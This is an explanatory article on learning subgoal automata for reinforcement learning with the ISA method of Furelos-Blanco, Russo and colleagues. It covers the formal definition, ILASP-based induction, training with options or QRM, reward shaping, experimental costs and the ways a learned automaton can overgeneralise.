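# Alessandra Russo and colleagues on learning subgoal automata for reinforcement learning

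## What a subgoal automaton is and how to read one

A subgoal automaton is a small diagram of a task. Its circles stand for stages of progress, and its arrows are labeled with the events that move an agent from one stage to the next. Two of the circles mark success and failure. Alessandra Russo, Professor in Applied Computational Logic at Imperial College London, works on programs that learn logical rules from examples. With Daniel Furelos-Blanco, Mark Law and Krysia Broda, also at Imperial, and Anders Jonsson of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, she developed a way for a reinforcement learning agent to learn a subgoal automaton for its task while it trains.

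They call the method ISA, short for Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning. They first described it in a paper of the same name (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019), which the AAAI conference published in 2020. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) gives a much longer account and came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in 2021.

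### What a reward-trained policy leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A *policy* maps states to actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

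None of this specifies the steps of the task. The running example is set in OfficeWorld, an environment that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a grid of 9 by 12 squares in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. Some squares hold coffee, one holds mail, one is the office, four are labeled A to D, and several hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent has to pick up coffee and bring it to the office without breaking a decoration. It gets a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 at every other step, so the reward doesn't indicate that the agent needed to pick up coffee first.

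A Q-learning table over the positions in this grid would hold 432 numbers, one for each of four moves in each of 108 squares. Someone inspecting the table could see which way the agent goes from any square, but would have to infer that it is going for coffee.

A second problem is that the agent can't always tell the right move from its coordinates. Suppose it starts at square (4,6), steps left onto coffee at (3,6), steps back to (4,6), and then goes down twice to the office at (4,4). The right move from (4,6) is left the first time and down the second, and no mapping from squares to moves can produce both. The full state of the task includes whether the agent has coffee, but the agent sees only its coordinates, which makes this a *partially observable* problem. The policy could instead depend on everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point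 out that the space of such histories becomes very large as episodes get longer. They use the automaton as a compact substitute for the history.

### Observables and traces

The automaton works with *observables*, named events that the agent can sense, rather than coordinates. The eight observables in OfficeWorld are coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. A *labelling function* maps what the agent sees at each step to the set of observables that hold at that step. Square (4,6) maps to the empty set, written {}, and square (3,6) maps to {coffee}. The output is a set because several observables can hold at once, for instance if coffee and the office share a square.

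A person chooses the observables and the labelling function before training starts, and ISA takes both as inputs. The diagram therefore describes the task in words that a person supplied.

Run an episode, apply the labelling function at each step, and the result is a *trace*, a sequence of sets of observables. The route above gives

{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}.

All coordinates and moves have dropped out. A different route on a different floor plan could give the same trace. What remains attached to it is how the episode ended, and there are three possibilities:

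- A *goal trace* ends in a state where the agent has completed the task, as this one does.
- A *dead-end trace* ends in a state where the episode is over and the task has failed. If the agent's first move from (4,6) is up, it lands on a decoration, and the trace is {}, {decoration}.
- An *incomplete trace* ends in a state that is not terminal at all. An agent that has picked up coffee and is still walking has so far produced an incomplete trace.

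The method assumes that the observables seen during an episode are enough to determine whether the episode has ended and whether it ended well. If decorations could break without the agent sensing it, no automaton over these observables could distinguish a broken decoration from an empty square.

### The definition

Formally, a subgoal automaton is a tuple of six components:

- $U$, the automaton's states (the circles), of which there are finitely many;
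- $\mathcal{O}$, the observables, also finite in number;
- $\delta_\varphi$, a deterministic transition function, which takes an automaton state and a set of observables and returns the next automaton state;
- $u_0$, the single initial state;
- $u_A$, the single accepting state, which stands for success;
- $u_R$, the single rejecting state, which means that the agent can no longer reach the goal.

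The accepting and rejecting states are absorbing: once there, the automaton stays there.

The subscript φ refers to the formulas on the edges. For each pair of different states $u$ and $u'$, φ gives a logical formula over the observables, and the automaton moves from $u$ to $u'$ when the current observation satisfies it. Observables in the current observation count as true and all others as false. If no outgoing formula holds, the automaton stays in its current state, so diagrams can omit the self-loops. If a formula is a disjunction (an "or") of several conjunctions, each conjunction gets its own edge between the same two states.

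These formulas are the *subgoals* that give the automaton its name. The automaton processes a trace by starting in $u_0$ and applying the transition function to each observation in turn. It accepts the trace if it finishes in $u_A$ and rejects it if it finishes in $u_R$. It is *valid* for a trace if the result matches how the episode ended, so it must accept goal traces, reject dead-end traces, and neither accept nor reject incomplete ones.

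### The Coffee automaton

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give a smallest possible automaton for the Coffee task, with four states ($u_0$, $u_1$, $u_A$ and $u_R$) and five edges. In the formulas, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

| From | To | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $u_1$ | coffee ∧ ¬office | The agent gets coffee somewhere other than the office |
| $u_0$ | $u_A$ | coffee ∧ office | Coffee and office are on one square, so the task is done at once |
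| $u_0$ | $u_R$ | decoration ∧ ¬coffee | The agent breaks a decoration before it has coffee |
| $u_1$ | $u_A$ | office | The agent, which already has coffee, reaches the office |
| $u_1$ | $u_R$ | decoration ∧ ¬office | The agent breaks a decoration on the way to the office |

Now take the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The automaton begins in $u_0$. The first observation is empty and satisfies none of the three formulas leaving $u_0$, so nothing changes. The second, {coffee}, makes "coffee" true and "office" false, which satisfies the formula on the edge to $u_1$. The two empty sets that follow satisfy neither of the formulas leaving $u_1$, and the automaton waits there while the agent walks. Then {office} arrives and it moves to $u_A$. The full sequence of states is

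$u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_A$,

six states for five observations, because the starting state counts too. It ends in the accepting state, and the trace was a goal trace, so the automaton has got this one right.

The automaton is in $u_0$ on the agent's first visit to square (4,6) and in $u_1$ on the second. A policy that takes both the square and the automaton state as input can go left the first time and down the second, which a policy that takes only the square as input could not do.

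### Reading the diagram

You can read the subgoals directly from the edges. The Coffee automaton includes only coffee, office and decoration. It omits the other five observables, mail and the letters A to D, because walking over them doesn't affect this task.

The sequence of edges encodes the order in which the agent must reach the subgoals. If the agent passes through the office before it has coffee, the observation {office} satisfies no edge leaving $u_0$, so the automaton stays in $u_0$. Once the agent has coffee, the same observation ends the task. In OfficeWorld's VisitABCD task, the agent must visit the four lettered squares in order, and the path to success is a single line through $u_0$, $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ and $u_A$.

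When several paths lead to $u_A$, the agent can complete the task in more than one way. Coffee has two such paths, depending on whether coffee and office coincide. CoffeeMail, where the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, is a clearer example. In slides that share the journal paper's title, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues draw this automaton with a fork after $u_0$. On one branch the agent picks up coffee and then mail, and on the other it picks up mail and then coffee. The branches meet again before the final edge, office, so the agent can collect the two items in either order but must go to the office last.

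The agent fails the task when the automaton enters $u_R$. In Coffee, this happens when the agent steps on a decoration, whether or not it is carrying coffee. If the episode reaches its step limit first, the automaton is still in $u_0$ or $u_1$, and the agent has neither completed nor failed the task.

During an episode, the automaton's current state shows how far the agent has progressed. In $u_1$, the agent has coffee but has not yet delivered it, however it got the coffee.

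The "¬coffee" on the edge from $u_0$ to $u_R$ keeps the automaton deterministic. No observation may satisfy the formulas on two edges that lead from one state to different states, and the simplest way to guarantee this is for some observable to appear plain on one edge and negated on the other. Read literally, "¬coffee" also makes a decoration safe when there is coffee on the same square, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues specify in the conference paper that OfficeWorld never puts a decoration on a square with anything else, so the negation makes no difference in the grid. Where exactly the negation goes can be arbitrary. In the slides, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues step through a training run on Coffee that ends with "office ∧ ¬decoration" on the edge from $u_1$ to success and plain "decoration" on the edge to failure, the reverse of the table. The two automata classify every trace the grid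 can produce in the same way. Anyone reading a learned automaton as a description of the task has to know which parts of a formula describe the task and which only keep the automaton deterministic, and the diagram alone doesn't show this.

The automaton also doesn't show how the agent gets from one subgoal to the next. The diagram doesn't place the coffee machine at (3,6) or show any walls. That knowledge is in the policies, which are still tables of numbers or, in larger environments, neural networks. Because the automaton leaves out these details, it can be used for many floor plans. For the conference paper, Russo and her colleagues trained agents on 100 random grids, with the objects and the agent in different places each time, and learned a single automaton per task for all of them.

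Subgoal automata are closely related to the *reward machines* of Toro Icarte and colleagues. Unlike a subgoal automaton, a reward machine has edges that return rewards and no explicit accepting or rejecting state. A subgoal automaton amounts to a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for entering $u_A$ and 0 otherwise.

### What the authors wanted it for

The papers present the method as a way to train better agents, although the diagrams it produces are also easy to read. When the conference paper appeared, researchers were already using automata to split tasks into parts, but they wrote those automata by hand, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues described learning them as largely an open problem. They hoped that an agent with an automaton could learn several sub-policies at once and transfer knowledge between tasks.

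The journal paper lists four potential benefits. Learning should become simpler, because fetching coffee is easier to master than fetching and delivering it. Exploration should improve, because the agent moves more quickly between levels of completion. The agent should be able to generalise between tasks that share subtasks, and might do so between Coffee and CoffeeMail, which both end with a trip to the office. Finally, the automaton can act as an external memory when the agent can't see the whole state, as it does at square (4,6).

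The list does not include readability. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues mention interpretability when they discuss related work, but as other researchers' aim. They note that Koul and colleagues (2019) turned a neural network's policy into a finite-state machine in order to interpret it, whereas ISA uses the structure of its automaton in training.

Russo has spoken about interpretability for years, though in general terms. Imperial College London's abstract for her inaugural lecture criticises "black box" systems and calls a knowledge-based approach key to holding AI to account. The page is undated, but its biography lists conference posts for 2019. On 15 December 2020 she spoke at the Royal Statistical Society's *Interpretable Machine Learning & Causal Inference Workshop*. Her slides, *Symbolic Machine Learning for Interpretable AI*, list "Learned models are not interpretable" among the drawbacks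 of ordinary machine learning and present symbolic learning as a way to produce models that people can read and computers can verify. The slides don't mention subgoal automata. Her undated Imperial profile, *Professor Alessandra Russo*, describes her methods as "robust, interpretable and explainable to humans".

Two later talks are closer to reinforcement learning. In the abstract of *Advances on Symbolic Machine Learning and Recent Applications to Software Engineering*, a keynote on 15 April 2024, Russo (2024) wrote that symbolic models "can be translated into natural language and understood by humans", and named agent learning as one application. In the abstract of *Learning with Logic*, a talk on 12 June 2026, Russo (2026) included policy learning among her applications and said her central question was how to build AI systems that are interpretable and robust as well as accurate.

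The 2024 remark can also serve as a test, which the Coffee automaton passes. It translates to "get coffee, then go to the office, and don't step on a decoration." It passes partly because someone had named the observables "coffee" and "office" in advance. If they were called x1 and x2, the logic would be the same, but the translation would be of little use.

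## Learning the automaton while the agent trains

ISA alternates between two learners. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the current automaton, and ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) computes a new automaton whenever an episode proves the current one wrong.

Besides the observables and the labelling function, a person has to supply κ, the maximum number of edges from one state to another. Each edge carries a single conjunction, so κ limits how many alternatives can lead directly from one state to another. Suppose a task is to get either coffee or mail and then go to the office. With κ = 2, "coffee" and "mail" can be parallel edges into one state, but with κ = 1 each needs a state of its own. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set κ to 1 in the main experiments of the journal paper. ISA finds the number of states itself.

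### How traces become examples

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming. A program is a list of facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out which statements can hold together under them. ILASP learns a program from examples of what the program should and shouldn't conclude, by searching a given set of rules for a smallest subset consistent with those examples.

ISA fixes much of the program in advance by giving ILASP the list of states and the general rules for running any subgoal automaton on a trace, so ILASP only has to learn the edges. For each trace, the rules yield "accept", "reject" or neither.

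The trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} becomes the facts obs(coffee, 1) and obs(office, 4), plus facts that list the steps from 0 to 4 and mark step 4 as the last. ISA attaches to each trace the conclusion the program must reach, which is "accept" but not "reject" for a goal trace, the reverse for a dead-end trace, and neither for an incomplete one.

In a one-page summary of the method, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show five such examples for the Coffee task. One is the goal trace above. Two are dead-end traces in which the agent breaks a decoration, once with coffee and once without. The other two are incomplete traces, one ending at the coffee and the other at the office without coffee. Without the incomplete traces, a single edge to success labeled "office" would fit the goal trace, and the automaton would not require coffee.

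The rules for the edges have an unusual form, because ILASP learns when an edge does *not* hold. Take the edge from $u_0$ to $u_1$ with the formula "coffee ∧ ¬office". With the word "fails" in place of the paper's symbol $\bar{\varphi}$, ILASP represents it like this:

```
ed(u0, u1, 1).
fails(u0, u1, 1, T) :- not obs(coffee, T), step(T).
fails(u0, u1, 1, T) :- obs(office, T), step(T).
```

The first line creates edge number 1 from $u_0$ to $u_1$. In the other two lines, ":-" means "if" and T is a step, so the edge fails at any step without coffee or with the office. Under one of the general rules, an edge holds whenever it exists and doesn't fail.

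Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose this form because ILASP requires a maximum rule length to be set before it starts. A rule that said directly when the edge holds would need one condition for each observable in the formula, so someone would have to guess the length of the longest formula. Too low a guess would make the right automaton impossible to express, and too high a guess would make the number of candidate rules huge. With eight observables, each of which can appear plain, negated or not at all, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible conjunctions for every edge. In the negated form, each rule mentions only one observable, and a longer formula just takes more rules. Each edge then has 17 candidate rules, one that creates the edge and two for each observable. A four-state Coffee automaton with κ = 1 has six possible edges, so ILASP has 102 rules to choose from.

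The journal paper proves that an automaton fits a set of traces if and only if its rules solve the corresponding ILASP task.

### Constraints on the search

So far, ILASP could still return a non-deterministic automaton. The agent could then be at two stages of the task at once, with no way to determine which policy to follow. To prevent this, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues turn the rule about plain and negated observables into a constraint that ILASP checks during the search, so it doesn't have to find complete automata and then discard them.

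The conference version used a weaker constraint that ruled out double transitions only on traces the agent had already produced. If a later observation satisfied two edges at once, ISA treated it as a counterexample and relearned the automaton.

A second constraint speeds up the search. The names $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are arbitrary, so an automaton with three intermediate states can appear in 3! = 6 versions that differ only in their numbering. Without the constraint, ILASP may work through all of them. The constraint fixes the numbering by a breadth-first traversal, which starts at $u_0$, follows its outgoing edges in a fixed order, and gives the next free number to each new state. It then does the same from $u_1$, and so on. The edges are ordered by their labels, which ISA compares much as a dictionary compares words, so every automaton has exactly one such numbering.

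The slides apply this to the forked CoffeeMail automaton, where two edges leave $u_0$, labelled "coffee ∧ ¬mail" and "mail". Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that "mail" comes first in the order, so the state after mail becomes $u_1$, the state after coffee $u_2$, and the state where the branches meet $u_3$. The conference version required every trace to visit states in increasing order, but no trace passes through both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so ILASP could still swap them. The symmetry-breaking constraint is optional, unlike the one on determinism.

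Two further settings affect the worked example below. First, ISA can compress traces by dropping empty observations and then merging repeats, which turns {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} into {coffee}, {office}. This is harmless in OfficeWorld, but it would remove information needed for a task such as "observe coffee twice in a row". Second, ISA can forbid edges whose formulas contain only negated observables. This assumes that a subgoal always involves something happening.

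### The loop

ISA begins with $u_0$, $u_A$ and $u_R$ and no edges, so the first automaton neither accepts nor rejects anything. At the start of each episode, it applies one transition for whatever the agent observes on its starting square. An agent that starts on coffee, for example, should start in the state for having coffee. Then, at every step:

1. The agent takes an action, and the labelling function returns the new observation.
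2. The automaton moves to its next state, and ISA adds the observation to the trace.
3. ISA checks whether the automaton is valid for the trace so far. If it isn't, for instance because the episode is still going but the automaton is already in $u_A$, the trace is a counterexample.
4. If the trace isn't a counterexample, the agent updates its Q-values and carries on.
5. If it is, ISA stores the trace and runs ILASP on all the stored traces. If no automaton with the current number of states fits them, ISA adds a state and tries again. Once ILASP has found an automaton, the episode ends and the next one uses the new automaton.

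As an exception to step 5, ISA doesn't run ILASP until the agent has reached the goal once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that in tasks with many dead ends, the learner would otherwise keep finding counterexamples that only refined the paths to failure. The drawback is that an agent that never reaches the goal on its own never gets an automaton to help it.

ILASP minimises the number of rules, while ISA's loop minimises the number of states by trying each size in turn and moving up only when no smaller automaton fits the traces. ISA never needs to return to a smaller size, because it only adds traces, and a size that couldn't fit the old traces can't fit them with a new one added. The result has the fewest states possible for the chosen κ, though a larger κ might allow fewer, as in the coffee-or-mail example.

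Relearning must also stop eventually, provided that the search space contains the target automaton. When an automaton fails on a trace, the learner stores that trace, and every later automaton must fit it. The learner therefore can't return to an automaton that has failed, and it can relearn only finitely many times because the search space is finite.

The condition about the target is needed because ISA can keep adding states. If a correct automaton with six states exists under the given κ, ISA never has to add a seventh, since that automaton fits every trace the agent could produce. If κ is too small or an important observable is missing, the number of states may have no limit. The proof shows that the counterexamples run out, so the last automaton is right about every trace the agent goes on to produce. This is slightly weaker than what Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe, which is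 that ISA ends with the target automaton or an equivalent one.

### Deriving the Coffee automaton

The following example sequence for the Coffee task is derived from the rules above, not taken from a reported run. It uses compressed traces and κ = 1. The agent breaks no decorations at first, and ISA leaves $u_R$ out until there is a dead-end trace.

The agent wanders until it happens to complete the task, producing the trace {coffee}, {office}. The automaton has no edges, so it is still in $u_0$ and the trace is a counterexample. A single edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$, with either "coffee" or "office" as its formula, is enough to accept the trace. Suppose ILASP returns "office".

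Later the agent walks into the office without coffee. The trace {office} is incomplete, but the automaton is in $u_A$. ILASP now has to find a formula that accepts the first trace but not this one, and "coffee" fits. This formula works until the agent next picks up coffee, when the automaton accepts {coffee}, which is also an incomplete trace.

At this point the automaton needs an intermediate state. Without one, some edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$ has to hold for {coffee} or for {office} to accept the goal trace. An edge that holds for {coffee} makes the automaton wrongly accept the trace {coffee}, and the same goes for {office}. A larger κ wouldn't help, because the same argument applies to every edge. ILASP reports that there is no solution, so ISA adds $u_1$.

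With the new state, ILASP can put "coffee" on an edge from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and "office" on an edge from $u_1$ to $u_A$. The automaton then classifies all three traces correctly. Without the ban on purely negative formulas, "¬mail" would have been just as good on the first edge, since it also holds for {coffee}.

Next, the agent starts an episode in a grid where coffee and the office share a square. It reaches the goal with the one-step trace {coffee, office}, but the automaton only gets as far as $u_1$. Since the trace has just one observation, the automaton needs a transition directly from $u_0$ to $u_A$. The formula on that transition must hold for {coffee, office} but not for {coffee} or {office} alone, so it has to include both, which gives "coffee ∧ office".

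The determinism constraint then changes an existing edge. The set {coffee, office} satisfies the new formula, but it also satisfies "coffee" on the edge to $u_1$, and the two edges must be mutually exclusive. If ILASP added "¬coffee" to the older edge, its formula could never be true, so it adds "¬office" instead, and the formula becomes "coffee ∧ ¬office".

The two edges to $u_R$ come from the dead-end traces {decoration} and {coffee}, {decoration}. On the edge from $u_0$, a single "¬coffee" excludes both other edges. Putting "¬decoration" on each of those edges instead would take one more rule, so the smallest solution is "decoration ∧ ¬coffee". For the two edges from $u_1$, ILASP can pair "office" with "decoration ∧ ¬office", or "office ∧ ¬decoration" with "decoration". Both options take the same number of rules, which explains why the automaton in the journal paper and the one in the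 slides differ only on the two edges from $u_1$.

In their slides, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues work through the same task in a different order. ILASP tries "coffee" first and "office" second, and a dead-end trace appears before either fails. The extra state is still needed because of the two incomplete traces.

### Training one option per edge

Once there is an automaton, the agent can use it in two ways. Both rely on *options*, sub-policies that run until a stopping condition holds. Here, an option stops when the observation satisfies the condition on any edge leaving the current automaton state, or when the episode ends.

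In the method that the journal paper calls HRL, for hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent learns one option for each edge. The option for "coffee ∧ ¬office" learns to reach a square with coffee but no office. It ignores the task's own reward and gets a reward of 1 for satisfying its formula, with optional penalties for dead ends and for each step taken. A separate chooser, the *metacontroller*, learns which option to start in each automaton state. When an option $\omega$ that began in square $s$ and automaton state $u$ ends after $k$ steps in $s'$ and $u'$, the chooser moves its estimate $Q_u(s, \omega)$ towards

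$$r + \gamma^k \max_{\omega'} Q_{u'}(s', \omega'),$$

where $r$ is the discounted task reward collected along the way.

Training an option requires only its formula, so the agent can learn to fetch coffee before it has ever delivered any. One step of experience can also train several options, including ones the agent isn't following at the time.

This independence also helps after ISA relearns the automaton, because only the chooser has to start from scratch. ISA stores option policies by formula, so when the same formula appears in the new automaton, the agent already has a policy for it. For a new formula, ISA copies the policy of the stored formula that shares the most non-negated observables. For example, when "coffee" becomes "coffee ∧ ¬office", the agent can start from what it knew about reaching coffee. ISA ignores negated observables in this comparison because, as Furelos-Blanco and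 colleagues point out, they usually come from the determinism constraint and give little information about the subgoal.

The drawback is that the best sequence of options may not be the best policy. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from the office. An option that has learned to reach coffee quickly goes to the first machine, so the whole trip takes 13 steps, when going to the second would take 7. The chooser can't correct this because it can only pick "get coffee", not which machine to use.

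### Training one policy per state

QRM (Q-learning for Reward Machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no chooser. The agent learns one policy for each automaton state, and the current state determines which one it follows. After action $a$ in square $s$ leads to $s'$ and moves the automaton from $u$ to $u'$, QRM moves $Q_u(s, a)$ towards

$$r(u, u') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s', a'),$$

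where $r(u, u')$ is 1 for entering $u_A$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate for $u$ depends on the estimates for $u'$, so the value of picking up coffee includes how far the office is from there. In the example with two machines, the agent would learn to go to the second. QRM makes this update for every automaton state after each step, by asking where the new observation would have led from that state. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that it converges to an optimal policy when the Q-values are in a table.

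With QRM, however, ISA resets all the Q-values whenever it relearns the automaton, so the agent has a better automaton but must learn its policies from scratch. The Q-values can't be reused because a policy in $u_0$ may head for coffee from some squares and for a shared coffee-and-office square from others, which leaves no single subgoal to match with the new automaton.

### Reward shaping

QRM has another difficulty, which is that no reward arrives until the agent completes the whole task. To give it earlier feedback, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues add a bonus for getting closer to $u_A$ in the automaton:

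$$F(u, u') = \gamma \Phi(u') - \Phi(u), \qquad \Phi(u) = |U| - d(u, u_A).$$

Here $|U|$ is the number of automaton states and $d(u, u_A)$ is the number of edges from $u$ to $u_A$. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used them in the conference paper partly to reduce the effect of the resets.

The distance can be the length of the shortest path or of the longest path that doesn't repeat a state. In the Coffee automaton, which has four states, the choice affects only $u_0$. Its shortest path to success has one edge, "coffee ∧ office", so Φ is 3. Its longest has two edges and goes through $u_1$, so Φ is 2. In both cases Φ is 3 for $u_1$ and 4 for $u_A$. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are:

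| Transition | Shortest distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| $u_0$ to $u_1$ (get coffee) | −0.03 | +0.97 |
| $u_0$ to $u_A$ (coffee and office together) | +0.96 | +1.96 |
| Stay in $u_1$ | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| $u_1$ to $u_A$ (deliver coffee) | +0.96 | +0.96 |

With the shortest distance, picking up coffee earns −0.03, the same as wandering around without it. This is because $u_0$ is one edge from success by that measure, even in a grid where coffee and the office are on different squares and the edge's condition can never be met. With the longest distance, picking up coffee earns +0.97.

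No path leads from $u_R$ to $u_A$, so the distance is infinite and the bonus for breaking a decoration is −∞. Because a Q-table can't use that value, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues replaced it with −100 in the conference experiments.

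## Checking a learned automaton and counting its cost

In the 2021 journal paper, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how much reward ISA's agents earned and how long ILASP took to learn their automata. Most agents earned nearly as much reward as agents given a handcrafted automaton from the first episode. Learning times ranged from under a second to hours. Neither measure tests whether an automaton describes its task correctly, so that needs a separate check.

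### The experiments

The tests cover three environments, with 20 runs per setting and a limit of two hours for each call to ILASP.

- In OfficeWorld, agents trained on Coffee, CoffeeMail and VisitABCD. Each task had 50 grids with randomly placed objects, and the agent played one episode in each grid in turn.
- CraftWorld, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a 39 by 39 grid of raw materials and tools. It has ten tasks and no dead ends. In GetGold, for example, the agent collects iron and wood in either order, then visits a factory and then a bridge. Each task had 100 random grids.
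- WaterWorld is a box of 12 moving balls in six colours, and the agent has to touch certain colours in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so neural networks replace the Q-tables. A single environment was enough, because the moving balls produce many different combinations of observables by themselves.

By default, ISA compressed the traces, allowed one edge from any state to another (κ = 1), and ruled out cycles and purely negative formulas.

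Agents that learned their automaton performed close to those with a handcrafted one in all three environments, though they were somewhat slower on VisitABCD, where ISA had to relearn the automaton several times before it settled. The clear exceptions were the three hardest CraftWorld tasks, MakeBed, MakeAxe and GetGem. Using HRL with penalties for steps and dead ends, ILASP hit the time limit on these tasks in 5, 4 and 9 of the 20 runs respectively. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues count a timed-out run as zero reward throughout, which accounts for the gap. Timeouts also depend on what the agent happens to experience. Without the penalties, MakeAxe timed out 8 times and MakeBed once.

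HRL usually converged faster than QRM, especially without reward shaping. Shaping by the longest path worked better than shaping by the shortest in Coffee and CoffeeMail, as expected from the bonuses in the previous section. The choice made no difference in VisitABCD, which has only one path to success. In WaterWorld, shaping barely helped and HRL did better than QRM, especially on the four-colour task. QRM was behind there even with a handcrafted automaton, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues conclude that resetting the Q-values was probably not the main cause of the gap.

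### Learning time

The table gives average results from 2021 for five tasks. The learner was a version called ILASP2, run on a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7 processor.

| Task | States | Counterexamples | Learning time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 s | 0 |
| CoffeeMail | 6 | 29.0 | 18.9 s | 0 |
| VisitABCD | 6 | 54.9 | 163.2 s | 0 |
| GetGold | 6 | 30.6 | 60.7 s | 0 |
| GetGem | 8 | 116.8 | 6,179.4 s | 9 of 20 |

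Each time listed is the total for all ILASP calls in a run. The averages leave out runs that timed out, so the GetGem figure underestimates the ILASP time a new run would need.

Much of the increase comes from the larger search, because each extra state adds more possible edges. There are 102 candidate rules for the four-state Coffee automaton, 340 for a six-state automaton in OfficeWorld and 833 for GetGem. ILASP looks for a subset of these rules, so each additional rule doubles the number of possible answers. ILASP must also show that no automaton of the current size fits the traces before ISA adds a state.

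The number of states can affect learning time more than the number of subgoals. One WaterWorld task requires red, green, blue and cyan in that order. Its automaton has five states, and ILASP learned it in 111.8 seconds. Another task requires red then green, with blue at any point. Its automaton has six states because it must track blue separately, and ILASP took 129.5 seconds to learn it.

For CoffeeMail, changing one setting at a time had these effects:

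| Change from the default | Learning time |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 s |
| Only the relevant observables | 1.5 s |
| No symmetry breaking | 277.4 s |
| Cycles allowed | 774.7 s |
| Two edges per pair of states (κ = 2) | 2,252.7 s (15 of 20 runs finished) |
| No trace compression | 9,314.6 s |

The last figure can exceed two hours because the limit applies to each call separately. Without compression, the average counterexample grew from 4 observations to 78. VisitABCD never finished without compression, and only one of its 20 runs finished with κ = 2.

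Symmetry breaking saves time and excludes only renumbered copies of automata. The other savings depend on assumptions about the task. To test the ban on cycles, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made a variant called CoffeeDrop, in which an agent that steps on a decoration drops its coffee and has to fetch more. ILASP learned the automaton in 0.6 seconds when cycles were allowed. With cycles forbidden, ISA found an automaton in only 10 of 20 runs, because the automaton needed more states the more times the agent had dropped its coffee. Someone reading one of those automata could wrongly conclude that the task limits how often the agent may drop the coffee.

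An automaton with κ = 1 cannot express some simple tasks. If the whole task is to reach either coffee or mail, the automaton needs two parallel edges from $u_0$ to $u_A$, and extra states cannot replace them.

Restricting the observables was the only change in the table that made learning faster than the default. CoffeeMail needs only coffee, mail, office and decoration, and leaving out the letters A to D cut the learning time by 92%. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had found the same reduction in the conference paper, with 10 runs on 100 grids. But a person who can pick out those four observables already knows which events matter, which is part of what a reader would hope to learn from the automaton.

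The limit on episode length also involves a trade-off. Raising it from 100 steps to 500 increased the time for CoffeeMail from 7.8 to 49.1 seconds, because longer episodes give longer traces. But if episodes are too short, the agent may never reach the goal, and then ISA doesn't learn an automaton. With 100 grids and a limit of 100 steps, only 9 of 20 runs on VisitABCD produced a goal trace.

### How a readable automaton can be wrong

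Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give an example of a grid for the Coffee task where the agent can't get to the office without passing the coffee. Every trace that contains the office also contains coffee before it, so a single edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$ labeled "office" fits everything the agent can experience. ILASP returns this automaton, which leaves out coffee, because it is smaller than the correct one. This is *overgeneralisation*, where the automaton fits every trace seen but omits part of the task.

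You couldn't detect the mistake from the agent's reward, because an agent that heads for the office in this grid picks up coffee on the way and completes the task. In the grid experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured reward on the same grids that the agents trained on, so an agent could score highly with an automaton that would fail elsewhere. The error matters to someone who reads the diagram and concludes that the task is just to reach the office, or who reuses the automaton on a floor plan where the route to the office doesn't pass the coffee.

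A milder version of this occurred in the experiments. In one set of random grids, coffee and the office shared a square in none of the first 10 grids but in at least one of the first 50, so ILASP needed the edge "coffee ∧ office" only for the larger set. For CoffeeMail, two sets of 100 grids led to slightly different automata.

In the other example, an observable reveals too much. If OfficeWorld had a ninth observable, g, which holds when the agent has reached the goal, a goal trace for Coffee might be {coffee}, {}, {office, g}. An automaton with a single edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$, labeled "g", would accept every goal trace and no others, and it would be as small as an automaton for this task can be. But it would be circular as a description of the task, because g holds only when the task is complete.

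More training can't fix either automaton. ISA relearns only when an episode contradicts the current automaton, and no episode can contradict these two. In the first case the agent never reaches the office without coffee, and in the second it never observes g before the goal. The convergence proof doesn't help, because it covers only traces the agent can produce. Many automata may classify all those traces the same way but differ on others. ISA picks one with the fewest states, which favours automata that leave things out.

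Training on varied environments solves the first problem. If one of the grids has a route to the office that avoids the coffee, the agent will eventually take it, and the trace {office} will rule out the faulty automaton. This is one reason Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained on sets of grids. Varying the grids doesn't help with g, which appears only at the goal on every floor plan.

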